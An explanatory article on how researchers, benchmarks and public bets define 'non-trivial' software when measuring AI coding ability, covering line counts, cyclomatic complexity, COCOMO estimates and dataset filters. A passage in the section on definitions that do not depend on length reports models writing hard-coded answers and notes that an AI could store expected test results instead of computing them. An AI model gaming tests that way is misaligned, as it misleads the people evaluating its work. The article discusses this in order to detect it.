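# What counts as non-trivial software in tests of AI coding ability

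## What a definition of non-trivial software has to settle

People often claim that AI can write non-trivial software, referring to large language models and to coding agents, which use these models to edit files, run commands and read the results. The claim is not specific enough to test, because software engineers have no agreed definition of "non-trivial". The term excludes toy programs, which are so small, isolated or conventional that writing one shows little about building software people rely on. A script that prints the first hundred primes is a toy, and the Linux kernel is not. Most software lies somewhere between them, so anyone who wants to test the claim has to choose a measure and a threshold above which code counts as non-trivial.

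Whether the sentence is true depends on five choices. Suppose the task is to write a spreadsheet program.

- **Which programs.** Success with a spreadsheet is weak evidence about database engines. "Software" might mean one program somebody picked, most programs of a given kind, or programs of every kind.
- **How large.** A spreadsheet that adds up columns may take 800 lines. One with charts, macros and import from other formats may take 80,000.
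- **How much is specified in advance.** The request could be a single sentence, a 300-page manual, or an existing human-written program to imitate (a reference program). A full specification removes much of the design work. A vague one leaves the design to the AI system, but it also leaves room to build something easy.
- **What counts as working.** This is the pass rule, the condition for counting a task as solved. A spreadsheet that gets 99 percent of its formulas right makes a fine demonstration, and no accountant could use it.
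- **What budget and reliability.** The inference budget is the tokens, steps, time or money that the system may spend on one attempt. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, which helps only if someone can tell the good attempt from the bad ones.

An AI system might spend $5,000 per attempt and, in one attempt out of ten, produce a 20,000-line spreadsheet program that passes 97 percent of its tests. Two careful people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether AI can write non-trivial software.

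### Size, breadth and expertise

The first two choices concern the substance of the software, which is usually measured in three ways. Size is how much code there is, in lines, files or functions. Domain breadth is how many different kinds of software a claim covers, such as compilers, databases and web services. Required expertise is how specialised a human would have to be to write the program. Size and required expertise can be assessed for a single program, but domain breadth can only be assessed across a collection of programs.

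A long program can be easier to write than a short one. Record-keeping software for a wholesale company might have 200 database tables, each with screens to list, add, edit and delete entries. At 250 lines per table, that makes 50,000 lines, and a competent junior developer could write nearly all of them by repeating one pattern. A routine that multiplies points on an elliptic curve for digital signatures, written so that its running time never depends on the secret key, takes only a few hundred lines. But its author needs to know finite-field arithmetic and have a good understanding of what compilers and processors do to such code, and a mistake can leak the key even when the routine passes every ordinary test. A threshold of 10,000 lines, which recurs in public bets on AI, would include the wholesaler's software but exclude the cryptographic routine.

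Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave a rough guideline in his article *The Mythical Man-Month* that compilers are three times as bad as ordinary batch application programs, and operating systems are three times as bad as compilers. If "bad" means effort per line, 10,000 lines of an operating system take as much work as 90,000 lines of a payroll program.

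Attempts to make such ratings precise went poorly. Some early cost estimators multiplied a program's size by a complexity factor taken from a curve of past projects. Boehm and Valerdi (2008) report in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* that the rating was purely subjective, and that moving a project from the 80th percentile of complexity to the 60th roughly halved the estimated effort. Some organisations even found that their programmers were more productive on complex software, because managers had assigned their best people to it. The time a project took can therefore be a misleading measure of its difficulty.

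### Counting lines and branches

Software size can be measured in lines of code, and most developers have a tool that counts them in seconds. The count varies a good deal with the programming language and the counting method, according to *Estimating Software Size*, guidance from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The guidance adds that many sizing methods have no standards body controlling their rules.

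The main division is between physical and logical lines of code. The *SLOCCount User's Guide* (Wheeler, 2004), the manual for a widely used counting program, defines a physical source line as one with at least one character that is neither white space nor part of a comment. A logical count is the number of statements, regardless of how they are split across lines. The manual from the US Air Force's cost analysis agency (AFCAA, 2012) has separate rules for logical, physical and total lines.

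A definition also has to settle which files to count. A checklist in the Software Engineering Institute's *SW Size Measurement* (1992) separates executable statements from declarations, comments and blank lines. It also separates code written by programmers from code produced by a generator or translator, new work from prior work, and the primary product from supporting material outside it. Wheeler's program counts identical files once and tries to skip generated ones, though he calls its methods for spotting them imperfect. These distinctions matter more for an AI system than for a human team, since an agent can copy in a library or generate a large table of data with almost no effort.

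A short function in the language Python shows how far the rules can diverge:

```python
def postage(grams, express):
    # Price in cents. No parcels over 2 kg.

    if grams > 2000: return None
    price = 120
    if grams > 100: price = 300
    if express: price = price * 2
    return price
```

The function takes up eight lines on the screen, or six physical lines without the comment and the blank line. A logical count gives nine: the header, three conditions, the three statements that depend on them, the first assignment to `price` and the final `return`. An automatic formatter that put each statement on its own line would raise the physical count from six to nine without changing what the program does.

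Neither count registers how tangled the code is. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the standard attempt to measure that. It is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, and the calculation starts from a control-flow graph, in which the nodes are steps of the program and the edges are the possible moves from one step to the next:

CC = E − N + 2P

E is the number of edges, N is the number of nodes, and P is the number of connected components (separate pieces of the graph). A single function has P = 1, so the formula becomes E − N + 2, as in INFLIBNET's teaching text *Cyclomatic Complexity*.

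The graph of the postage function has nine nodes, one for each of the eight statements below the header and one for the exit. Each of the three conditions has two edges leading out, one for true and one for false. The other five statements have one edge each, and both `return` statements lead to the exit. So E = 11, N = 9 and P = 1, and the complexity is 11 − 9 + 2 = 4. The same text gives a shortcut, the number of decision points plus one, which is also 4 because the function has three conditions.

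A short program can have a higher cyclomatic complexity than a long one. The US National Bureau of Standards (1982) devoted a section of its report on the measure to small programs with high complexity and large ones with relatively low complexity. For example, 25 `if` statements in a row, each guarding one assignment, take about 50 lines and have a complexity of 26, with 2^25 (about 33.5 million) routes through them, while 5,000 assignments in a row have a complexity of 1.

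Recent benchmark data show the same thing on a smaller scale. *CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built coding tasks from functions in public repositories and compared them with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Its Python tasks that call outside libraries average 18.3 lines and a complexity of 2.6, compared with 7.3 lines and 2.8 for HumanEval. The longer tasks have slightly fewer branches on average, and the postage function, though a toy, has a higher complexity than either average.

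Adding up complexity over a whole program does not help much, because the total behaves like another measure of size. Two hundred unconnected functions like `postage` have E = 2,200, N = 1,800 and P = 200, so their total complexity is 800, or an average of four per function. The average would be the same if the functions formed a working system.

### From lines to months of work

A line count means little to most readers, and a natural wish is to turn it into human effort. The best-known formula for doing so is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. Its basic version for small teams on familiar work, which Boehm called the organic mode, is:

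effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

For 10,000 lines, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^1.05, or about 27 person-months. A companion formula gives the calendar time as 2.5 × (person-months)^0.38, which is a little under nine months and implies a team of three. Because the exponent in the effort formula is above 1, effort grows slightly faster than size, so doubling the program to 20,000 lines raises the effort to about 56 person-months, a little more than double.

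The conversion depends on many assumptions. In *A decision support system for planning, control and auditing of DOD software*, a US Navy postgraduate thesis, Sullivan and Darabond (1986) summarise the conditions for the organic mode as a stable development environment, minimal need for new architectures or algorithms, loose coupling with other systems, and usually no more than 50,000 lines, excluding comments. Two other modes cover harder circumstances. A 10,000-line program converts to about 40 person-months in the intermediate mode and about 57 in the "embedded" mode, which is for software inside a larger system with rigid interfaces and high reliability requirements. Someone has to judge the difficulty of the project to choose a mode before calculating the effort.

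The months also cover design, testing and documentation, according to Wheeler, whose counting program prints a COCOMO estimate under every line count. He cites Boehm's finding that coding and unit testing take about 40 percent of the effort on a project of 8,000 lines, which would be roughly 11 of the 27 months. Sullivan and Darabond note that the estimates leave out requirements analysis, the work of deciding what the software should do. An AI system that starts from a complete specification and produces code without documentation has therefore done only part of the work counted in the 27 months.

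Boehm calibrated the model on 63 projects that the aerospace company TRW completed between 1964 and 1979, and he let project managers' judgement influence the numbers. Even on those projects, the basic version came within a factor of two of the true effort only 60 percent of the time. For a 27-month estimate, the true figure would be between about 13 and 54 months in three cases out of five.

Boehm's more detailed version uses a coefficient of 3.2 and 15 multipliers, most of which are unrelated to length. The multiplier for product complexity ranges from 0.70 for mostly straight-line code to 1.65 for, among other things, code that depends on the timing of devices. That difference alone can raise the estimate for 10,000 lines from about 25 person-months to 59. The multiplier for programmer capability ranges from 1.42 for people at the 15th percentile to 0.70 for those at the 90th.

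Boehm meant the formula for planning, with an expected size as the input. Applying it to finished AI code to get a human-time estimate (how long a skilled person without AI help would need for the same task) assumes that a human team would have written the same number of lines. Padding in the code therefore raises the estimate. If the AI system used 20,000 lines where a good team would have used 10,000, the estimate is about twice what it should be.

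### Modules, systems and products

Two distinctions from 1975 concern the kind of work involved, and only indirectly the amount. The first comes from Frank DeRemer and Hans Kron's *Programming-in-the-large versus programming-in-the-small* (1975), which argued that arranging many modules into a system is a different intellectual activity from writing the individual modules, and that it should have its own language for stating which module provides what to which. Writing the postage function is programming in the small. Programming in the large includes deciding that postage belongs in one module and tax in another, deciding what each may depend on in the other, and working out what breaks when a third module changes.

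This explains why the 200 unconnected functions above are unimpressive despite their length. It also matters for test design, because when a benchmark supplies the file layout and function signatures, the programming in the large is already done and the AI system only has to fill in modules, however many lines that takes.

The second distinction, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), is between a program and a programming product. Brooks used it to explain why companies had not replaced all their large teams with pairs of programmers in garages, despite newspaper stories of such pairs outdoing large teams. The pair writes a program, which its author can run on the machine where it was developed. Anybody can run, test, repair and extend a programming product, which needs generalised inputs, a substantial bank of test cases and thorough documentation. Brooks's rule of thumb was that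 turning a working, debugged program into such a product at least triples its cost.

A program can also become a component of a programming system. Its inputs and outputs must then conform exactly to defined interfaces, it must stay within a budget of memory and computer time, and developers must test it with the other components, in combinations whose number grows very fast as components are added. Brooks again put the cost at three or more times that of the plain program. A programming systems product, which he called "the truly useful object", meets both sets of demands and costs nine times as much as the plain program.

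The factors are one experienced manager's estimates from the 1960s, too rough to support an exact figure of nine. But the gap they describe is real and appears in productivity figures. Brooks mentioned a reported rate of 1,000 statements per person per year for industrial teams. At that rate, 10,000 statements would take ten person-years, while the COCOMO formula for small, familiar projects estimates a little over two person-years for 10,000 lines. Statements and lines are different units, and the projects were different too, but much of the gap is probably due to what each team had to deliver.

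If an AI agent's code runs once on the machine where the agent wrote it, that is evidence that the agent has written a program in Brooks's sense. Most automated tests check whether the code's outputs are correct, but few check whether someone who didn't write it could repair it a year later.

### Why benchmark authors struggle to fix a threshold

Size, at least, has no natural threshold at which the work changes character. Under the organic COCOMO formula, the effort needed for an extra thousand lines rises smoothly, from about 2.5 person-months in a program of 1,000 lines to 2.8 in one of 10,000 and 3.1 in one of 50,000. The difference between 9,900 and 10,100 lines is smaller than the difference between counting physical and logical lines. Brooks's and DeRemer and Kron's distinctions come closer to natural breaks, but neither corresponds to a line count. Both also have borderline cases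 in practice, such as a program whose documentation is only partly adequate or a system of just two modules.

Structural measures also fail for the simplest code, where one would expect them to work best. Zhang and colleagues aimed for functions with a cyclomatic complexity of about 2 to 10, but conceded that such analysis cannot distinguish a meaningful task from a trivial one. They used a language model to decide, and its judgments agreed almost perfectly with those of human experts. This is a reasonable solution, but it means that their benchmark relies on informed opinion to define "trivial".

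The next obstacle is that larger tasks take more work to specify and grade, and even tiny ones take a lot. For *The Fault in our Stars* (2024), Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues spent about 650 person-hours checking 3,566 task descriptions from nine benchmarks of that period for spelling errors, unclear wording and similar faults, or about 11 minutes a description. Most of these tasks were coding exercises that needed little or no surrounding code, and the reference solutions in HumanEval average 54 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). A spreadsheet program has thousands of behaviours. A benchmark designer must either describe each one in the task or leave it out of the grading, because it is unfair to test behaviour the task never mentioned. Any behaviour left untested can be wrong without anyone noticing.

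The need for automatic grading affects which tasks a benchmark includes. Zhang and colleagues kept a function only if their automatically generated tests, around 500 per task, exercised every branch of it. This rule makes the grading trustworthy, but it excluded functions with defensive code for situations that should never arise and functions whose error handling depends on external systems. The researchers acknowledge that real code contains both. An earlier step had already discarded every function that relied on the rest of its own project. So the qualities that make software substantial in Brooks's sense, such as robustness and fitting in with other components, are among the first that a benchmark loses when it requires clean automatic grading.

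Finally, a definition has to settle whether its threshold rises as AI systems improve. A benchmark is most informative when current systems pass some of it and fail the rest, which tempts benchmark designers to set the threshold near whatever is hard at the time. OpenAI reported in 2021 that its Codex model solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval's problems at the first attempt. By mid-2024 leading models were above 90 percent, and few people would now call writing a seven-line function a serious test. But if "non-trivial" means "beyond current systems", then by definition no system can ever write non-trivial software.

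Basing the threshold on human practice avoids that circularity, but human practice changes too. Boehm and Valerdi write that by 1995 the assumptions behind the 1981 model were becoming obsolete, including step-by-step development and only occasional reuse of existing code. Boehm's group built a second version based on 161 newer projects. An online shop that would have taken a small team months to build in 1998 now takes one developer days with off-the-shelf parts. A threshold in person-months therefore needs a date and a list of the tools and libraries the hypothetical developer may use.

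## Filters that remove trivial code from research datasets

Large research datasets of code hold thousands or millions of functions, so the researchers who assemble them have to define "trivial" precisely enough for a script to keep or drop each function. Their rules are some of the most explicit definitions of trivial code available, and a few of the researchers also reported what happened when they changed the threshold.

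### Cut-offs at 10, 30 and 100 lines

The simplest rule is a minimum length. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, compared methods for telling AI-written code from human-written code, using programming puzzles from CodeNet, a collection of human submissions that IBM released. They dropped every puzzle whose human solutions were all shorter than 30 lines, because trivial problems rarely come up in practice and problems with longer solutions tend to be harder. After they applied this and other requirements, such as solutions in eight programming languages, 729 puzzles remained.

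Two earlier studies of AI-written code had used cut-offs of 10 and 100 lines, so Xu and colleagues counted how many puzzles each cut-off from 10 to 100 lines would remove, in steps of ten. The number rose rapidly above 50 lines and steeply above 80, and they worried that a filter that strict would also remove non-trivial puzzles. They chose 30 lines as a "safe value" and checked the removed puzzles by hand. All were trivial or had no valid submissions.

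That check covers only puzzles removed by mistake. Trivial puzzles could still get through, because a puzzle is kept if any human solution, in any language, reaches 30 lines. One puzzle the researchers print, about medians of subarrays, takes nine lines in Python, which has a library function for medians, while the C version has to sort the numbers itself. In the final dataset, 4,135 of the 11,664 human solutions (35 percent) are under 30 lines, as are at least two thirds of the AI-written ones.

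The difficulty scores support the same conclusion. The researchers split the remaining puzzles into three equal groups, and the easiest group has scores of 200 points or less. In their printed example of a 200-point puzzle, the task is to determine whether a sumo wrestler can still win eight of fifteen matches given the results so far, which only requires counting the losses.

The cut-off also affects the study's main result. Xu and colleagues were testing a detection method that relies on how predictable code is to a language model. Its best version scored 70 percent on solutions of up to 20 lines and 88 percent on those over 50, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. With a 100-line minimum for each solution, the method would probably have scored higher.

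### A band of complexity

Zhang and colleagues limited CODE2BENCH to code with a cyclomatic complexity of 2 to 10. They considered code without branches, which has a complexity of 1, too simple to be a challenge.

The stated reasons for the complexity ceiling are that language models may fail to write highly complex functions correctly, that automated tests have trouble covering every path through them, and that in real projects such functions often depend on other code that the benchmark cannot control. The last two reasons concern what the benchmark can grade rather than difficulty, yet they lead it to exclude the functions that are most clearly non-trivial by its own measure. A high score on these tasks is therefore evidence about moderately branching functions, and much weaker evidence about the hardest ones in the same repositories.

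The language model that makes the final decision is told to consider more than complexity. It must reject getters and setters, which only read or store a value, and long functions made up of repetitive assignments. For tasks that use outside libraries, it must also reject functions that require highly specialised domain knowledge, which would probably exclude the elliptic-curve routine described earlier. This rule deliberately removes code because of the expertise it requires, even though required expertise is one of the main things that can make software substantial.

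The evidence that this judge agrees with human experts comes from 50 functions. Two experienced programmers agreed on labels for them, and the model's labels matched theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. If the sample was evenly split between trivial and meaningful functions, a kappa of 0.95 means the model disagreed with the programmers on about one function in 50.

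Scores fell sharply on the filtered tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in mid-2025, solved 97 percent of HumanEval but only 40 percent of the self-contained Python tasks in CODE2BENCH, which have an average complexity of 5.3. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to the filter, because the new tasks also came from code written after the model's training data ended and had far more tests than HumanEval's problems, which have about eight each.

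### One extra condition at the same cut-off

ExeBench is a collection of 6.56 million C functions that researchers use to train and test decompilers, programs that recover source code from compiled software. In *ExeBench-FHD*, Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran (2026) looked for functions that make those tests misleading. One problem they found was trivial functions, which raise average scores because they are easy to decompile.

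One research dataset labels a function as trivial if its body is empty, is a single return statement, or has at most two lines, not counting blank lines and comments. These functions make up 27.8 percent of the dataset. They were left in so that each user can decide whether to exclude them.

They also tested how much the two-line limit matters. They raised the limit to ten lines on a test split of 2,134 functions, then added the condition that a trivial function must contain no `if`, `for`, `while` or `switch`.

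| Rule for calling a function trivial | Share of the test split that counts as non-trivial |
|---|---|
| At most 2 lines, or a single return statement | about 73% |
| At most 10 lines | 24.8% |
| At most 10 lines and no branches or loops | 53.4% |

The share of code counted as non-trivial falls steadily as the minimum line count rises, with no sudden drop that might mark a natural boundary. Ashok and colleagues concluded that choosing a cut-off involves a trade-off and that the data don't determine it.

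The two ten-line rules differ only in how they treat short functions with a branch or loop. About 75 percent of the functions in the split have ten lines or fewer, but only about 47 percent are that short and have no branches. The difference, 28.6 percent or roughly 610 functions, is the share that is trivial under the plain line rule and non-trivial under the combined one. A line-by-line C translation of the postage function from the previous section would fall in this group, since its body has five lines of code and three conditions.

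Two researchers could both use a ten-line limit on this split and report results for "non-trivial functions", but the one who filters by length alone would keep about 530 functions, while the one who removes only short functions without branches would keep about 1,140. Adding the branch condition also makes the exact line limit less important, because raising the limit then removes only additional straight-line functions and the share of non-trivial functions falls more slowly.

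The combined rule is not clearly better. Programmers often deliberately avoid branches in code like the elliptic-curve routine so that its running time doesn't depend on the key. The combined rule would count ten lines of such code as trivial, but not a ten-line function with one routine `if`.

Keeping only functions that run also makes a dataset more trivial, because short functions that depend on nothing else are the easiest to build. Among the functions that the researchers managed to compile, link and convert back into assembly code, 39.7 percent were trivial, compared with 27.8 percent overall.

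### Definitions that do not depend on length

A long program can be trivial if it does no real computation. *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that answer a question by writing and running a program specific to that question. The paper calls such a program trivial if the answer is hard-coded.

In one of their examples, the model had to count the large objects in a picture that were in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. It wrote a program that set two counters to zero, discussed the picture in comments, and then set the counters to 2 and 1. The program output 3, but the correct answer was 1. With the researchers' method, the model first listed the objects and their positions as data, then wrote a function that went through the list and counted the matching objects, which gave the right answer.

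One filter removes code that does not use its input to compute the answer. By this test, more than half of the programs that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote with a standard prompting method were trivial, even on tasks well suited to programming.

A program can pass the test and still be incorrect. On a task about sequences of brackets, the method of Stein and colleagues raised the share of non-trivial programs from 9 to 89 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, but accuracy fell from 64 to 61 percent. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same task, the share rose from 7 to 95 percent and accuracy from 18 to 51 percent.

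Almost any working program passes this test, including the postage function, so it is more useful for catching one kind of cheating. An AI system that has seen the tests for a spreadsheet program could store the expected results instead of calculating them, and a line count would not reveal this. Zhang and colleagues apply a simpler version of this idea by discarding functions that can only return constants.

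Another definition asks how far a function's dependencies reach. Siddiq and colleagues used a scale from earlier work by Yu and colleagues, which has six levels:

- **Self-contained:** the function needs only what is built into the language.
- **Standard library:** it also imports modules that come with the language.
- **Public library:** it needs packages that anyone can download.
- **Class:** it uses other code from its own class.
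- **File:** it uses code elsewhere in the same file.
- **Project:** it uses code from other files in the project.

The benchmarks they profiled are low on this scale. HumanEval needs at most the standard library, for example, and PandasEval needs one public library.

Reach has little to do with difficulty. A one-line function that calls code in another file is at the project level, while a self-contained cryptographic routine is at the lowest level. But reach does show whether writing a function requires understanding code elsewhere, which is part of what DeRemer and Kron meant by programming in the large. Length and branch counts don't measure this. CODE2BENCH covers only the three lowest levels.

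### Comparing older benchmarks with project code

If no single measure is enough, a natural response is to combine several. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared four older benchmarks with code from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from issues reported in real Python projects. They used seven metrics:

1. cyclomatic complexity
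2. compound conditions and expressions
3. levels of nesting
4. advanced constructs such as threads, recursion and decorators (wrappers that modify a function)
5. calls to third-party libraries
6. dependencies between classes
7. dependencies within a class

The SWE-bench code was higher on all seven. The four older benchmarks had no dependencies between classes at all.

The researchers also combined the metrics into a relative complexity score:

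RC = (1/7) × the sum over the seven metrics of min(C / T, 1)

C is the program's value on a metric, and T is the average value for the SWE-bench code. A program that matches SWE-bench on one metric and has zero on the other six scores 1/7, or about 0.14. HumanEval averages 0.04. CRUXEval, a set of short functions for testing whether models can predict what code does, averages 0.02. ClassEval, which consists of whole classes, reaches only 0.16.

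These figures probably overstate the structural difference. For SWE-bench, the researchers measured whole classes from files that a bug fix had changed, while a HumanEval solution is typically a single short function. Most of the metrics are totals, so they increase with the amount of code. A fairer comparison would divide the totals by code length, or compare pieces of code of similar size.

It is also easy to raise the score without adding anything useful. Chen and colleagues built GeneBench, a tool that rewrites benchmark programs to make them more complex while keeping their behaviour the same. One toy program is a short function that strips characters from a piece of text and capitalises the last letter. The rewritten version does the same task but is 20 times more complex by the researchers' measure. It does part of the work in a separate thread, moves one expression to another file,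 adds a decorator that has no effect, and runs a statistical test on six fixed numbers, then ignores the result.

The added complexity lowered the performance of 13 AI models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, by an average of 35 percent on tasks such as fixing bugs, translating code and predicting outputs. All of these tasks start from existing code, so the added complexity may only have made the programs harder to read. The result does not show that programs with high scores are harder to write.

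In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models 865 programming tasks from four benchmarks and checked whether the models failed more often when the reference solution was more complex. The models did fail more often on complex tasks in LiveCodeBench, which collects recent programming-contest problems. Individual metrics such as length and cyclomatic complexity explained up to 32 percent of the variation in failures there. The relationship was weak and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks, including HumanEval.

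The comparison between benchmarks gives even less support for complexity as a measure of difficulty. The LiveCodeBench solutions have an average cyclomatic complexity of 9, and those in the hard subset of BigCodeBench, where many tasks use outside libraries, average 4.7. Yet the models failed 31 to 63 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 68 to 77 percent of the BigCodeBench ones. Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues found that many BigCodeBench failures came from vague task descriptions paired with tests that required unstated details, such as particular column names in an output file. A high failure rate can therefore indicate a badly specified task, and it is no more reliable than complexity for identifying non-trivial code.

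### Sorting whole repositories

Repositories are harder to filter than functions, which are small and well defined. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and could contain almost anything. In *The Promises and Perils of Mining GitHub* (2014), Kalliamvakou and colleagues warned that most projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, were personal and inactive. People also used the site for free storage and to host web pages. A random sample of repositories therefore represents serious software poorly.

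Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues (2017), in *Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects*, tried to separate serious projects from the rest by looking for evidence of sound engineering practice. This evidence included documentation, unit tests, a licence, continuous integration (automatic building and testing of each change), issue tracking, a sustained history of changes and a community of contributors. They measured these features in about 1.86 million repositories and trained classifiers on hand-labelled examples.

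They then tested the classifiers on 200 repositories with known labels and compared them with a much simpler filter that keeps any repository with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks or likes). Precision is the share of kept repositories that are engineered projects, and recall is the share of all engineered projects that the filter keeps.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | For every 100 engineered projects |
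|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 stars | 97% | 32% | keeps 32, plus about 1 other repository |
| Best classifier | 82% | 86% | keeps 86, plus about 19 other repositories |

The star filter lets through few trivial projects, but it also removes two thirds of the engineered ones. That loss doesn't matter to someone who needs 50 good projects for a benchmark. Someone estimating what share of real software an AI system could write needs a filter with high recall, because the missing projects may differ from the popular ones. Internal business software, for instance, is usually private and never gets a star.

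Star filters affect current benchmarks too. Zhang and colleagues took functions only from repositories with at least 500 stars and a commit (a recorded change) in the previous three years. Raising the minimum from 10 stars to 500 can only reduce recall. They partly made up for this by sampling across ten domains, such as web software and machine learning, but still included only popular projects within each domain.

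Later methods group repositories by patterns in their commit logs, without labelled training examples. The groups match human labels about as well as the results of Munaiah and colleagues' classifiers do.

Good engineering practice doesn't show that a program is substantial. A repository can have tests, documentation and a licence but only a dozen lines of code. The JavaScript package left-pad, which adds characters to the start of a piece of text, was 11 lines long and took almost no skill to write, yet its removal from a public registry in 2016 broke software builds around the world. A filter based on engineering practice could also easily reject a 50,000-line simulation that one person wrote without tests or a licence.

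### Checks against human judgement

Some of the filters are supported by much more evidence than others. The table also shows whether each function-level rule would remove the postage function, ignoring differences between programming languages.

| Filter | Verdict on the postage function | Check against human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: drop a puzzle if all human solutions are under 30 lines | Dropped, unless someone wrote a much longer version | Researchers read the removed puzzles |
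| Zhang and colleagues: complexity from 2 to 10, then an AI judge | Within the band, with a complexity of 4 | Two programmers labelled 50 functions to test the judge, but not the band |
| Ashok and colleagues: flag bodies of at most two lines | Not flagged | None reported |
| Stein and colleagues: reject hard-coded answers | Accepted | A language model and a code interpreter apply the criteria |
| Munaiah and colleagues: classify repositories by engineering practice | Does not apply to single functions | 200 labelled repositories, with precision and recall |

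Munaiah and colleagues have the strongest evidence, because they measured both kinds of error and tested a simpler rule on the same repositories. But their sample of 200 repositories is small. If about half were engineered projects, the margin of error on the 86 percent recall would be about seven percentage points either way.

The check by Zhang and colleagues supports their AI judge, but they offer only arguments for the limits of 2 and 10. Ashok and colleagues describe their line limit as a design choice, and their sensitivity test shows the effect of choosing differently. Xu and colleagues have good evidence that 30 lines is not too strict for their puzzles, but little evidence that it is strict enough.

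Researchers could test a line threshold the way Munaiah and colleagues tested stars. Several programmers would label a few hundred programs of different lengths as trivial or non-trivial, without seeing the line counts, and researchers would report precision and recall at each possible cut-off. The labels would also show how often experienced programmers disagree, which limits how accurate any cut-off can be.

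## Bets and forecasts on programs of 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 lines

People who bet on AI-written software also have to set a threshold before anyone knows what AI systems will produce. Several public bets and forecasts use 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 lines. By the COCOMO formula for small teams on familiar work, programs of these sizes take about 5, 27 and 146 person-months. Each bet also has other conditions, some of which could decide the outcome regardless of the line count.

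### Marcus's criterion and the bet with Brundage

The 10,000-line threshold became well known through an open letter to Elon Musk, who had said in 2022 that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, offered to bet $100,000 against it. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (Marcus, 2022) listed five things that Marcus predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Marcus had adapted the list from a text that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts.

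The fourth item was to reliably write "bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a written specification in ordinary language or from conversations with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries did not count. The other items were understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

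Within a week, other people, starting with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, had raised the stake to $500,000, and Fortune (2022) had published the conditions. Musk had not replied. Shorter versions of the coding item soon circulated. *Mantic Monday* (2022), a forecasting column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, described the item as writing bug-free code of at least 10,000 lines from natural-language specifications, omitting "reliably", the non-expert user and the rule about libraries.

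In December 2024, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus on ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the tasks and the terms. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above about 91 percent.

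The coding item has the same wording as in 2022, but the bet adds a budget and a procedure. A panel of judges with broad discretion decides whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. This is generous for software, because at $15,000 a month per developer, 27 person-months cost about $400,000. An AI system could therefore pass while costing more than the human team. The judges may also count a task as feasible if nobody has bothered to attempt it, which protects Brundage from losing over tasks with no commercial value.

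The mathematics item changed after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The clarified version covers only proofs that rest on existing formal libraries, or can do so after a limited amount of extra reading, and it requires success on 20 out of 20 papers. The coding item doesn't specify a sample or a pass rate.

The coding item alone doesn't settle the bet. Three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. If AI fails at all three, it can score at most seven, and Brundage loses even if AI writes perfect software. Soon after the bet began, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. Because they were forecasting the whole bet, that figure is weak evidence of what they thought of the coding item.

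### How each clause could decide the outcome

The bet does not say what success rate counts as "reliably." A reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that one success could be a fluke and that the bet was open to cherry-picking. An AI system that gets 19 of every 20 programs right would pass if the judges took "reliably" to mean 90 percent and fail if they took it to mean 99 percent.

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that users write, one question did specify a line count. *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line...* concerned restructuring an existing codebase, and its conditions included 95 percent average reliability. One trader called the conditions unrealistic, estimating that GPT-4 was right about 80 percent of the time on the average task. A further uncertainty was whether one contrived example would be enough or the judge would pick random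 repositories of 10,000 lines.

A system needs 59 successes in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its true success rate is above 95 percent. The mathematics item requires 20 successes out of 20, which only shows, at the same confidence level, that the rate is above 86 percent. For the coding item, each trial is a program of at least 10,000 lines that someone has to check for bugs.

"Bug-free" is a much stricter standard than it sounds for a 10,000-line program, because one obscure error would fail a program that thousands of people use happily. If bugs occur at random at a rate of one per 1,000 lines, a program of this length has ten on average and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having none. For 95 percent of such programs to have no bugs, the rate would have to fall to about one per 195,000 lines. A judge could also never confirm success by ordinary testing, because a program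 can pass every test anyone has thought of and still contain a bug.

A program's line count does not show how difficult it is to write. Another of Marcus and Brundage's readers noted that an operating system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, the newsletter site where the bet appeared. The same reader estimated that 10,000 lines of Prolog, a concise logic language, can express hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of Cobol, a wordy business language. The reader had no solution to offer, because specifying the difficulty risked defining the task too narrowly.

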